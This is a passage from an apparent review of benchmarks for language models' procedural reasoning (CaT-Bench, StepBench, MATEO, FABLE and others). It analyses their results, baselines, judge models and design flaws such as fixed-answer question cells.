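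GPT-4o did better on CaT-Bench when it answered first and explained afterwards (0.70) than when it wrote a chain of thought before answering (0.60). A language model generates text in order, so an explanation cannot affect an answer that precedes it. The gain over answers without explanations must therefore come from the prompt, which asked for a justification and prescribed a format.

The result is also weak evidence about reasoning in general, because Lal and colleagues compared the two orders only on GPT-4o and instructed it in every prompt, including the one for chain of thought, to answer in one sentence. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 0.80, the best result they report. It still did somewhat better on dependent pairs (F1 of 0.83) than on independent ones (0.76). Five solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's answer-only score from 0.49 to 0.68, while a majority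 vote over several answers made no difference.

Crowd workers rated the explanations for 480 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The three strongest models averaged about 3.8 and Llama 3 8B averaged 3.3. Lal and colleagues then set the rating to zero wherever the yes/no answer was wrong, which lowered GPT-4o's average from 3.84 to 2.93. They concluded that people on average do not agree with the models' reasoning, but this depends heavily on the zeros, which lie below the bottom of the scale. The size of the drop is more informative because it can be used to estimate how raters scored the explanations for wrong answers. If GPT-4o was wrong as often on these questions as on the whole test, those explanations averaged about 3.1, so raters were on average neutral about reasons given for a false conclusion.

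Lal and colleagues also read 50 explanations that GPT-4o gave for wrong answers. In 40%, the model missed an indirect link. For example, it wrote that cooling the shortcakes does not depend on mixing the flour, overlooking the baking in between. In another 38%, it missed an effect or precondition. Most of the sampled errors were therefore overlooked dependencies, but the table implies that about three quarters of GPT-4o's errors in this setting were the opposite mistake, calling independent steps dependent. The sample therefore does little to explain the bias.

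### Drawing the graph: TaskLAMA

*TaskLAMA* (Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can produce the whole graph, both the steps and the dependencies between them, when given only the task. Its 1,612 everyday tasks include installing a light switch and planning a wedding in Italy. One group of annotators wrote the steps for each task, and another marked the dependencies, 11,105 in total.

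The researchers first tested the arrows separately by giving a model the task and two of the human-written steps and asking whether one had to come before the other.

| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | 47.5 |
| Prompted with examples and chain of thought | 49.6 |
| Always "no dependency" | 53.8 |
| After tuning the prompt on training tasks | 78.6 |

Both prompted versions did worse than always giving the same answer. The order of the printed steps can't explain this, because the model never saw the full list. For the last row, the researchers replaced the written prompt with a set of numbers, which they adjusted using training tasks. They take the improvement as evidence that the model doesn't show its understanding without some tuning. Tuning may also have fitted the prompt to what these annotators counted as a dependency, which a plain prompt would not convey.

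To score complete graphs, Yuan and colleagues matched the generated steps to the human-written ones and compared the wording of the steps directly before each. Linking the generated steps into a chain, in the order the model wrote them, scored 18.3 out of 100. Asking the model about each pair of steps separately scored 13.6, and the tuned prompt scored 18.0. It is apparently easier to get the model's knowledge of step order from the list it writes than from its answers to direct questions.

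### Newer tests with pictures

o1-preview's 0.80 appears to be the latest published score on CaT-Bench itself. Researchers have since moved on to similar tests that include images.

*ISO-Bench* (Sadana, Lal and Zhou, 2025) uses frames from instructional videos about cooking, car maintenance and crafts. Each of its 764 questions shows one frame and two to four written steps from the same procedure, and asks whether the pictured step must happen before (or after) the written ones. People scored a macro F1 of 0.98 on a sample of 200 questions. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.62. o3 identified dependent and independent cases equally often, but GPT-4o and o4-mini leaned towards calling steps dependent. In 38 of 100 wrong explanations from GPT-4o and o3, the model misread the picture or matched it to the wrong step, and in the other 62 it got the dependency itself wrong.

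The most recent test is in *MATEO* (Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi, 2026). It uses 300 recipes from an Italian cooking website, with a photograph for every step and graphs drawn by paid crowd workers. A model is given two steps without the rest of the recipe and answers three questions: must A happen before B, must A happen after B, and can the two be done in parallel? Exactly one answer should be "yes". The test then presents the same steps in the opposite order, and the model gets credit only if it is right both times. This is a better check on order than the CaT-Bench swap, because a model that always answers "before" fails on every dependent pair.

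OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the highest score, 0.74, on a fifth of the test questions. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.68 on the full test. Roccabruna and colleagues count 1,573 independent pairs of steps in the test and 993 dependent ones, so calling every pair independent would score about 0.61. They do not report this baseline, which GPT-5.1 beat by roughly 13 points. With text alone, GPT-5.1's best score was 0.62, about the same as the baseline, but a model that sees only two steps may not know what "the mixture" refers to.

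With no instructions beyond the three questions, every model scored below 0.3, most of them far below. Contradictory answers, such as "yes" to two of the questions, count as wrong, so these scores don't simply measure knowledge of cooking. General rules explaining what the three relations mean helped a great deal. GPT-5.1's F1 on independent pairs rose from 0.39 to 0.79 with the rules, and to 0.87 when it also had to reason about preconditions and effects. Its F1 on "before" pairs hardly changed. In this test, the bias towards dependence mostly disappeared once the model was told what counts as a dependence. The CaT-Bench prompts contain no such definition, so some of the "yes" answers there may come from reading "must" as "does, in this recipe".

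The order in which the steps appear still matters. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reasoning step by step, had an F1 of 0.79 when the step to do first was shown first, and 0.42 when it was shown second. GPT-5.1's F1 dropped less, from 0.78 to 0.69.

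## Restoring the order of steps and finding wrong ones

CaT-Bench and MATEO test two steps at a time, while StepBench, from October 2026, tests whole procedures. Rahmani and colleagues built its five tasks on the same 6,885 how-to procedures. A model has to supply a missing step, find a wrong one or put shuffled steps back in order. Because the tasks share these procedures, harder texts can't explain a lower score on one task.

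### From wikiHow articles to test questions

The procedures come from 3,637 wikiHow articles in 81 categories. Many articles describe several methods, which Rahmani and colleagues treated as separate procedures, giving 10,305 candidates. In a first pass, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 removed texts that aren't procedures, such as collections of advice, leaving 6,944. In a second pass, it deleted steps it classified as unnecessary and reordered the others where their order seemed wrong. The final procedures have a median of four steps and about seven words per step.

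Three people checked 200 examples from each pass. GPT-4.1's first-pass decisions matched the majority's in 82.0% of cases. The majority judged 81.5% of the cleaned-up procedures correct, meaning that they kept all the necessary steps, dropped the unnecessary ones and had a logical order. Nearly one in five reference procedures may therefore be flawed, although the annotators also disagreed with one another in 10 to 15% of cases. Some of the reference orders come from GPT-4.1 rather than the wikiHow writer, and Rahmani and colleagues do not report how many.

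The five tasks are:

1. Choose the last step from four options.
2. Choose a missing step from four options, with a gap showing where it belongs.
3. Find the one step that comes from a different procedure.
4. Put shuffled steps back in order.
5. Write the next step, given the goal and the steps so far.

Models also wrote complete plans from the goal alone.

For the first two tasks, a program that measures similarity in meaning picks the wrong options from the steps of other procedures. One option is the step closest to the correct answer, another is the step from the same category that best fits the procedure as a whole, and the last comes from a different category. This makes the questions hard, but some may have two right answers. If the missing step is "Let the paint dry", the closest step elsewhere on wikiHow could mean the same thing.

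### Results for 12 models

The table shows nine of the 14 configurations that Rahmani and colleagues tested (some models ran with two settings). The first four columns give the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. The last two give the percentage in which a separate judge model found no serious error.

| | Last step | Missing step | Wrong step | Reordering | Next step | Full plan |
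|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.7 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.8 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A Reasoning | 67.9 | 43.9 | 60.5 | 51.8 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 65.4 | 43.6 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 53.9 | 24.9 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
| Command A | 65.5 | 59.1 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 70.7 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.4 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 38.0 | 64.1 | 11.2 |
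| Qwen3 4B, July 2025 version | 42.4 | 28.2 | 49.9 | 35.2 | 68.2 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 50.4 | 53.6 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best reordering score, 63.0%, without extended reasoning, so it could probably do better with it. Reasoning had mixed effects in other models. Turning on reasoning for Qwen3 32B added 13 points on missing steps but only one on reordering. Command A Reasoning scored 7 points higher than Command A on reordering but 15 points lower on missing steps, though these are two different models.

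Several smaller models did no better than random guessing (25%) on missing steps. This may be because the program selected wrong options for their similarity to the rest of the text, so a model that simply picks the most similar option would often be wrong.

Longer procedures are much harder to reorder. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the reference order of 86.8% of two-step procedures and 33.1% of those with nine steps or more. Random guessing would get half of the two-step procedures right and almost none of the long ones.

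The effect of length on finding the wrong step, by contrast, varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 68.5% on four-step procedures to 80.3% on those with nine or more, perhaps because a longer text gives more evidence of what belongs in it. Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 51.1% on three-step procedures to 42.5% on those with seven or eight. But its lead over random guessing grew from about 18 percentage points to 29, because a guess is right one time in three on a three-step procedure and about one time in seven on the longer ones. Qwen3 4B was also far better at finding a wrong step in the last position (59.7%) than in the first (27.2%), which suggests a bias toward later steps.

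### Shuffled recipes and partial credit

Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, ran a similar reordering test on Food.com recipes with six to eight steps. They tried to exclude recipes with interchangeable steps by asking a Llama 3 model twice whether every step depends on the one before. They kept the 1,740 of 5,000 recipes for which it answered yes both times.

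The filter was unreliable. Anika and Miah's main example is an apple and cheese casserole, in which the cook mixes a batter in two steps, places apples in a dish, spreads the batter over them and bakes. The apples can go into the dish before, between or after the two mixing steps, so the recipe has three valid orders. Its last "step" is the line "serves 4-6", which isn't an action. Llama 3's explanation for labeling a quinoa recipe strictly ordered mentions soy milk and a blender, neither of which is in the recipe.

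They scored the answers with four measures that give partial credit. Step accuracy is the share of steps in exactly the right position. Kendall's tau compares every pair of steps and is 1 if all pairs are in the reference order, 0 if half are and −1 if none are. The longest common subsequence is the largest set of steps in the right relative order, as a share of all steps. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the answer into the reference, divided by the number of steps, so lower is better. StepBench reverses the edit distance scale so that 100 is a perfect score.

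The table shows scores without solved examples in the prompt.

| | Step accuracy | Kendall's tau | Longest common subsequence | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model, did best. Three solved examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's step accuracy to 0.45 but lowered Qwen3 8B's to 0.63, and five examples were no better than three. With three examples, GPT-4o mini's step accuracy fell from 0.73 on six-step recipes to 0.56 on eight-step ones.

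All five models also did worse when shuffling moved the steps further from their original places. Anika and Miah interpret this as difficulty with more heavily disordered steps. It could also mean that the models tend to leave steps in place, since a model that copied the shuffled list unchanged would show the same decline.

### When a different order is also right

Exact match accepts only one of the omelette recipe's 8 valid orders, and partial credit does not solve this problem. The table applies Anika and Miah's measures to four reorderings of the recipe's steps, counting insertions, deletions and replacements as edits. The last column gives the number of dependencies each order breaks.

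| Order | Difference from the printed recipe | Step accuracy | Kendall's tau | Longest common subsequence | Edit distance | Broken dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-1-2-3-5 | cheese grated first | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4-2-1-3-5 | cheese first, butter before eggs | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1-3-2-4-5 | eggs poured in before the butter melts | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
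| 1-2-3-5-4 | cheese grated after folding | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |

The first two orders make a good omelette and the last two don't, but none of the four measures ranks either good order above a bad one. Only the last column, which requires someone to have written down the dependencies, separates the good orders from the bad ones. It also shows which mistake the cook made.

StepBench has no such annotations, so nobody knows how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are valid orders. Its edit-distance score shows only that they are usually close to the reference order. On procedures with nine or more steps the score was 76.6, and because correct answers count as 100, the wrong ones must average about 65. For a nine-step procedure, that is about three edits, enough to misplace one or two steps.

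Rahmani and colleagues do not report how well people reorder the steps either. *Understanding Multimodal Procedural Knowledge by Sequencing Multimodal Instructional Manuals* (Wu, Spangher and colleagues, 2021) provides the nearest comparison. Crowd workers sorted the shuffled steps of 300 wikiHow tasks, each cut to at most five steps and chosen because its steps have a natural order. Working from the text alone, they matched the writer's order 66.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's 63.0% is evidently not far from what people manage, though it was measured on different procedures with much shorter descriptions of each step.

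Wu and colleagues also had other workers list alternative orders that would work. Accepting these raised the human score to 71.4%. This correction is probably too small, because people asked to think of alternatives apparently miss most of them. The workers agreed on alternatives for only 49 of the 300 wikiHow tasks and 12 of 100 recipes, but many recipes must have several valid orders. In the annotated recipes behind CaT-Bench, independent pairs of steps were more common than dependent ones until the researchers removed some of the independent ones.

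Business processes have the same problem. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a study of the economics of automation, had GPT-5 mini reorder 345 lists of steps documented by practitioners. The model reproduced 24% of the lists exactly and put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order. One list consists of processing supplier invoices, reimbursing expenses and managing company credit cards, which a firm does in parallel. Demirer and colleagues point out that when the model's order for such a list differs from the documented one, this doesn't show whether the model understands sequence.

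Demirer and colleagues then used eight public logs of what organisations did, covering matters such as traffic fines, sepsis care and loans. The logs list the steps of 215,715 cases with their times. If one step came before another in at least 80% of the cases that include both, they counted the order as real. GPT-5 mini got 79% of these pairs right, and most of its errors came from misreading terse labels. The method needs no annotators, but it picks up habitual orders as well as necessary ones. For example, if every cook in a restaurant happened to grate the cheese for an omelette last, the records would show a strict order that the recipe doesn't require.

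Drawing the arrows by hand is feasible at this scale, since Sakaguchi and colleagues collected graphs for almost as many procedures as StepBench contains. Having a language model draw them would be riskier. In *To Skip, to Swap or to Not Swap?*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven families of models could tell if steps in manuals are sequential, interchangeable or optional. Larger models did better, but all of them were inconsistent about which pairs are interchangeable and which are sequential, though no pair can be both.

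### Full plans and the model that judges them

A plan written from scratch can't match a reference word for word, so StepBench uses a judge model, StepEval, to look for critical failures. These are errors that would keep the reader from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's plan for turning all-purpose flour into cake flour fails because it calls for sifting the flour several times but never for adding the cornstarch. A different order of steps is acceptable if it doesn't affect the outcome.

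The idea comes from *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026). In early trials, some annotators called every difference from the reference critical, and others overlooked obvious failures. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.59 after better training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. StepBench's annotators reached 0.61.

StepEval is a version of Qwen3 8B that Rahmani and colleagues trained on 82,000 judgments by GPT-5. On 200 plans that three people had marked, it agreed with the majority 82.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. It accepted 84.8% of the plans that people considered sound. If that rate held for every model, no model could score much above 85%, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%. Either the sample was too small to measure the rate well or StepEval is more lenient with some models' plans than with others'. Chang and colleagues rescored plans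 from three companies' models with four judges, and the scores changed but the ranking stayed the same.

Scored by exact match, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to restore 37% of the reference orders, yet StepEval found a critical failure in only 8% of the plans the model wrote for the same goals. Writing a plan is a different task, since the model chooses its own steps, but the gap is another sign that many of the reordering failures are harmless and that exact match may not measure understanding of order well.

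Across the 14 configurations, reordering scores and full-plan scores have a rank correlation of 0.96. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the tasks scored without a judge could serve as a signal of plan quality. But 14 configurations are few, and they aren't independent, since six are Qwen3 models and two are the same Gemini model at different settings. Even if they were independent, the plausible range for the correlation would be about 0.87 to 0.99. Choosing the last step has a correlation of 0.95 with full-plan scores, and a higher one than reordering when only one configuration per model is counted, so there is little reason to single out reordering. Any two skills that improve with a model's size and quality would correlate across a group that runs from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.6 Sol.

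A rank correlation also hides large differences between scores. Qwen3 4B reordered 38.0% of procedures correctly and wrote acceptable plans for 11.2% of goals, while Llama 3.1 8B reordered 16.0% correctly and wrote acceptable plans for 53.6%. Both models rank near the bottom on both tasks, so this mismatch barely affects the rank correlation. The correlation between the scores themselves is only about 0.67.

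### Procedures published in 2026

wikiHow is public, so a model may have seen the articles in training and could restore an order from memory. Rahmani and colleagues therefore collected 214 procedures from articles created in 2026, after the release of every tested model except possibly GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training dates they could not verify. The table shows the average change from the main set, in percentage points, after adjusting for category and length.

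| Last step | Missing step | Wrong step | Reordering | Next step | Full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −8.3 | −7.5 | −16.2 |

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that memorisation has limited influence, because scores on the first three tasks and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But the other three scores fell for every configuration, and reordering is the task where remembering an article would help most. Gemini 3 Flash lost about 20 points on reordering and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 11.7, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.1. Stronger models may have memorised more, or Llama 3.1 8B may have lost little because its score was already low, at 16.0%.

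The new procedures could also be harder because their goals are shorter, averaging 7.1 words instead of 10.6. This leaves a model more room to write a sensible plan for something other than what the article describes. With 214 procedures, one model's score is uncertain by up to about 7 points either way.

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of memorisation directly by training two open models on web pages that appeared 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times and having them write plans for the procedures on those pages. The models nearly memorised the repeated pages, but the share of plans without a critical failure rose by at most 3.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.1 points for the 32-billion one. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 16-point fall in full-plan scores on StepBench. The experiment did not include reordering, where a memorised page supplies the exact answer.

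## Questions taken from program analysis: recipes, routes and plans

To build FABLE, Pallagani and colleagues used a program to mark the dependencies that StepBench leaves unmarked. For each procedure, the program records which steps must come before others and how each entity passes from step to step, then writes questions whose answers follow from that record. The questions imitate data-flow analysis, a software engineering method that tracks how code sets, uses and overwrites values.

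### Following values through a program

Data-flow analysis establishes facts about a program without running it. Take four lines of code:

```
1  a = 5
2  b = a + 1
3  a = b * 2
4  print(a)
```

A line that sets a value is a definition. The definition of *a* in line 1 reaches line 2, which uses the value 5, but it doesn't reach line 4, because line 3 sets *a* again. The variable *b* is live after line 2, since line 3 uses it, and dead after line 3. Compilers rely on such facts, for example to reuse the memory of a dead variable.

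For reaching definitions, the calculation goes line by line:

out = (in \ kill) ∪ gen

Here *in* is the set of definitions in force before the line, *kill* contains those the line replaces, and *gen* contains the one it adds. Before line 3, the definitions in force are *a* from line 1 and *b* from line 2. Line 3 removes the definition of *a* from line 1 and adds a new one. The STRIPS rule for the state after an action has the same form, with *kill* as the delete list and *gen* as the add list.

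Programs also branch. If line 3 ran only under some condition, line 4 might print either 5 or 12, and both definitions of *a* would reach it. Some analyses therefore check whether a fact holds on at least one path through the program, and others whether it holds on every path. Branching causes much of the difficulty of analyzing real software. Driving directions and finished plans have only one path, so analyzing them avoids most of that difficulty.

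### The eight analyses

FABLE uses eight analyses. The table gives the purpose of each in software and one of the benchmark's sample questions, lightly reworded.

| Analysis | What it establishes about a program | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching definitions | whether a value set at one point is still in force at another | In step 3, is the cook using the oven from step 1? |
| Very busy expressions | whether every path uses a result before its inputs change | Is step 1 a very busy expression? (route) |
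| Available expressions | whether an earlier result is still up to date | Is the oven from step 1 still available in step 2? |
| Live variables | whether the program will use a value again before overwriting it | Are the eggs live after step 3? |
| Interval analysis | what range of numbers a variable can hold | How much time passes between steps 9 and 13? (route) |
| Type-state analysis | whether the program uses things only in a valid state, such as reading a file only after opening it | Can the driver do step 5 without completing step 4? |
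| Taint analysis | whether untrusted data can reach a sensitive place | Does using eggs in step 2 create a safety concern? |
| Concurrency analysis | whether two operations can run at once | Can the cook preheat (step 1) and bake (step 3) at the same time? |

A prompt contains the software definition, the goal, the steps, the question and an instruction to reply "yes" or "no" without explaining. Interval questions instead ask for a range or a position in the sequence.

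Questions with the same name can be quite different for recipes, routes and plans. For very busy expressions, the sample recipe question is whether the cook uses a saucepan in several later steps, while the sample plan question is whether the next step uses an effect of the current one. For intervals, the answer for a recipe is the last length of time mentioned in a step, which a model can copy, but for a route the model must add up driving times.

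### Three sources of procedures

The recipes come from a collection scraped from four cooking websites in 2017. Pallagani and colleagues used only the Allrecipes part and dropped recipes with fewer than three steps, which left 74,031. A language-processing program then picked out phrases that might name entities, and rules deleted units of measurement, uninformative containers and vague words such as "mixture". The researchers ranked the remaining entities by frequency, took the smallest set that would still yield 100 questions per analysis, and removed unsuitable words by hand. They kept only the 1,382 recipes (fewer than 2% of the 74,031) whose entities were all on that list.

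The result is a set of simple recipes made from common ingredients. Deleting "mixture" is also risky. In the omelette recipe, the egg mixture connects whisking the eggs to pouring them into the pan. Other rules link words such as "batter" and "sauce" back to their main ingredient, which may restore some of these connections.

The 1,500 routes are driving directions from Valhalla, an open-source routing engine that uses OpenStreetMap data. The researchers drew pairs of airports, hospitals, historic sites and government buildings in the same US state, at most 150 kilometres apart. They ran Valhalla on each pair with five settings, such as avoiding highways, and kept three routes with different wording for each of 500 pairs. They added the distance and driving time to ambiguous instructions, such as a bare "Turn right".

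The 1,378 plans, found by the planner Fast Downward, solve puzzles from four domains used in planning competitions. Hanoi is about moving disks between pegs, Gripper about a robot carrying balls between rooms, Ferry about shipping cars one at a time, and Driverlog about delivering packages by truck. Since each domain lists its actions' preconditions and effects in PDDL, a program can work out the dependencies exactly.

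| | Procedures | Average steps | Most steps | Questions generated | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 1,382 | 4.2 | 17 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Routes | 1,500 | 17.3 | 56 | 800 | 800 |
| Plans | 1,378 | 6.8 | 15 | 11,024 | 800 |

Pallagani and colleagues write that they translated the plans into English, but all eight of their sample prompts for plans use formal notation, such as board(c2, l1) for loading car c2 onto the ferry at location l1. If the other plan prompts look the same, a third of the benchmark isn't ordinary procedural text.

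### From graphs to answers

The program builds two graphs for each procedure. The step-dependency graph has an arrow from one step to another if the first must precede the second, as in the drawing of the omelette recipe. In the entity-flow graph, each arrow carries an entity from one step to another. For the omelette, an arrow labeled "egg mixture" would run from step 1, which creates the mixture, to step 3, which uses it. For plans, both graphs follow from the preconditions and effects. For routes, each step leads to the next. Recipes are harder because the program has to infer the arrows from verbs, their objects and phrases such as "meanwhile" and "after stirring".

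In a 2026 revision of the paper, Pallagani and colleagues use a recipe for shrimp pasta as an example. The cook heats oil in step 3, adds shrimp in step 4 and tosses the pasta in the same skillet in step 6. One question template is whether a later step uses an entity from an earlier one, here whether step 6 uses the oil from step 3. The program traces the oil from step 3 through step 4 to step 6, finds no step that replaces or discards it, and records the answer "yes". The model being tested receives only the text and the question.

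Each plan gives one question per analysis, which is why plans make up most of the 13,424 questions generated. The researchers then selected 100 questions for each of the 24 combinations of domain and analysis, for a total of 2,400.

Two of the researchers reviewed all 800 recipe answers and replaced those they doubted, but they were looking for answers that didn't match the graphs, so an error in a graph could go unnoticed. For routes, they checked 40 questions (5%) and 30 of the 1,500 routes. They report no check of the plan questions. The revised paper adds an audit of 50 procedures per domain, which found no systematic errors, but it doesn't give an error rate.

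### Scores of three small models

Pallagani and colleagues tested three open models of about 8 billion parameters each: the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the general-purpose model Llama 3.1, and IBM's programming model Granite Code. Each table cell gives their accuracies in percent, in that order. If every question in a cell has the same correct answer, that answer follows in brackets.

| | Plans | Routes | Recipes |
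|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching definitions | 92 / 67 / 55 | 99 / 62 / 48 | 81 / 79 / 63 (yes) |
| Very busy expressions | 97 / 79 / 84 | 100 / 48 / 35 (no) | 80 / 23 / 23 |
| Available expressions | 87 / 55 / 89 | 64 / 44 / 85 (yes) | 75 / 32 / 77 (yes) |
| Live variables | 97 / 56 / 52 | 84 / 46 / 48 | 93 / 47 / 60 |
| Interval analysis | 31 / 8 / 16 | 39 / 2 / 0 | 96 / 80 / 67 |
| Type-state analysis | 94 / 51 / 47 | 100 / 83 / 69 (no) | 86 / 85 / 46 (no) |
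| Taint analysis | 100 / 42 / 27 | 65 / 45 / 52 (yes) | 80 / 73 / 35 (yes) |
| Concurrency analysis | 63 / 52 / 62 | 100 / 72 / 59 (no) | 80 / 49 / 34 (no) |
| Average | 82.6 / 51.3 / 54.0 | 81.4 / 50.3 / 49.5 | 83.9 / 58.5 / 50.6 |

The last row averages the eight scores above it. The paper's summary table gives different figures for some averages, including 43.6% for Granite on recipes. The gains over random guessing that Pallagani and colleagues report agree with the averages here, so the summary table is probably wrong.

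DeepSeek-R1 was far ahead in every domain, while Llama and Granite mostly stayed close to 50%. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which forbade explanations. Only DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, could still work things out in writing. It took 6 to 11 seconds per question, compared with less than half a second for the others. On interval questions about routes, it took more than 30 seconds.

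Interval questions were the hardest in plans and routes. One sample question asks how much time passes between steps 9 and 13 of a route in Michigan. The relevant instructions are to turn after 283–346 seconds, again after 39–48 and again after 412–504, which adds up to 734–898 seconds. It is unclear whether to include the drive described in step 13, which would make the answer 843–1,032 seconds. The sample prompts also list route steps as unnumbered bullets, so a model has to count lines to find step 9. In the revised paper, Pallagani and colleagues write that interval questions test the use of context rather than direct arithmetic, but this one requires both, and a model can fail it without losing track of the route.

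Llama and Granite scored 23% on very busy expressions in recipes. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models probably applied a different interpretation of the question from the one built into the program that labeled the answers.

### Cells with a single answer

Five of the eight question types for recipes and five of the eight for routes each have a correct answer that never changes, so the answer is fixed in 10 of the 24 combinations of question type and domain. Always giving the fixed answer would score 100% on these 10, where DeepSeek-R1 averaged 83.1%, Llama 61.0% and Granite 55.5%. Pallagani and colleagues compare the models only with random guessing, which scored 47 to 50% in each domain.

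The choice of baseline also affects a model's lead across whole domains. A responder that gave the fixed answers in those ten cells, flipped a coin on the other yes/no questions and got every interval question wrong would score 75% on both routes and recipes without reading any steps. DeepSeek-R1 beat random guessing by 31 points on routes and 37 on recipes, but it beat this responder by 6 and 9 points.

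A real model isn't told which cells are fixed, so nothing suggests that DeepSeek-R1 exploited them. But the type of text and the form of the question often reveal the answer. Steps 6 and 10 of a set of driving directions can't happen at once, whatever the steps are, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model followed the route.

The random baseline averages 50% on routes, which is odd because only seven of the eight cells contain yes/no questions. Random guessing must also have been right on roughly half of the interval questions in the eighth. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got 39% of these right, Llama 2% and Granite none. Pallagani and colleagues describe such low scores as near chance, and they don't report the baseline for each cell.

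There may be an eleventh fixed cell. The sample taint question for plans asks whether any step interferes with the preconditions of the step right after it. This can't happen in a valid plan, because a step whose preconditions don't hold isn't applicable. Fast Downward produces only valid plans, so if all 100 questions follow this template, the answer is always "no". DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on this cell, Llama 42% and Granite 27%.

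### Answer habits

When every question in a cell has the same correct answer, the model's accuracy also gives the rate at which it says "no". DeepSeek-R1 said "no" to 80–100% of the questions in cells where "no" is always correct, and to 19–36% where "yes" is always correct, so it clearly responded to the content of the questions, or at least to their general type. Llama was much less consistent. It said "no" to 85% of the type-state questions on recipes, where "no" was correct, and to 68% of those on available expressions, where "yes" was correct.

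A model's answering habits can explain some of this. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several wordings. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 2,003 of 3,394 English questions of the form "Is this clause valid?" It answered "yes" to 2,004 when asked the opposite, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

Braun concludes that models lean towards "no" in English. On the plain yes/no questions, all five models did give the negative answer more often than they had when choosing between two named options, but on the "disagree" questions, every model said "no" less often than its earlier choices implied. The safer conclusion is that the form of a question can shift a model's answers regardless of meaning. If every question in a cell has the same answer, a model that tends to give that answer will score higher whether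 or not it understands the questions.

### Doubtful reasons for the fixed answers

FABLE has no question about parallel recipe steps with the answer "yes", so a model that wrongly treats every recipe as strictly sequential answers all of these questions correctly. Pallagani and colleagues say that recipe steps can never run in parallel because most actions have strict dependencies. But their shrimp pasta recipe has the cook heat the oil while the pasta cooks, and the revised paper describes the graph as recording this concurrency. A sample recipe for bulgur pilaf also tells the cook to heat oil while the eggs are cooking. Lal and colleagues and Roccabruna and colleagues found that independent steps are common in annotated recipes.

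The fixed answer to the taint questions about recipes and routes is "yes", but the explanations given for them point to "no". For recipes, the explanation is that cooking makes the ingredients safe. The sample question asks whether the eggs in a carrot cake batter create a potential safety concern. Raw eggs do, but baking removes it. For routes, Pallagani and colleagues explain that nothing becomes contaminated. The sample route question makes more sense than this explanation, because it asks about turning left at a step where the directions say to turn right, and a wrong turn does spoil the rest of the route.

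In recipes, the answer to an available-expressions question is always "yes" because the scheme assumes that ingredients persist once introduced. This assumption is more accurate for equipment such as ovens than for food. In the omelette recipe, the whole eggs are gone after step 1 and the block of cheese is gone by step 5. The entity-flow graph is supposed to record this kind of consumption, so questions with the answer "no" should have been easy to generate.

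### The defence and the limits

Pallagani and colleagues disclose the fixed answers, attribute them to the structure of the domains, and deny that they make the test trivial. In the revised paper, they add that they kept these questions on purpose, to see whether models can infer the general constraints of a domain. They take people's good results and the wide variation among models as proof that the questions aren't trivial.

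This is a fair defence of the low scores, because a model that answers that a driver can do step 10 before step 6 has missed something basic about directions. It is a much weaker defence of the high scores, because a model that has only learned to treat directions as sequential would give the same correct answers as one that follows every step. For recipes, adding a few questions with the opposite answer would distinguish the two. Some questions about strictly sequential routes can have only one answer, and it would be better to report those separately from the average.

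The paper also lists its limits. Each analysis has only one formal interpretation, and a looser definition might give different results. All the prompts used one style, with no solved examples and no request for a chain of thought. Yes/no answers don't show when reasoning is partly correct.

The eleven yes/no cells without a declared fixed answer might still be unbalanced between "yes" and "no". Pallagani and colleagues don't report the counts, so readers can't calculate a proper baseline from the paper alone. Their data page gives a licence but no description of the questions, although anyone could download the files and count the answers.

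### The human baseline and larger models

For the revised paper, four annotators with graduate-level training in computer science answered 96 questions, four from each cell. They averaged 96.1% and agreed well with one another. The questions are therefore clear enough for people with this background, who may find terms such as "live" and "available" more natural than a cook would.

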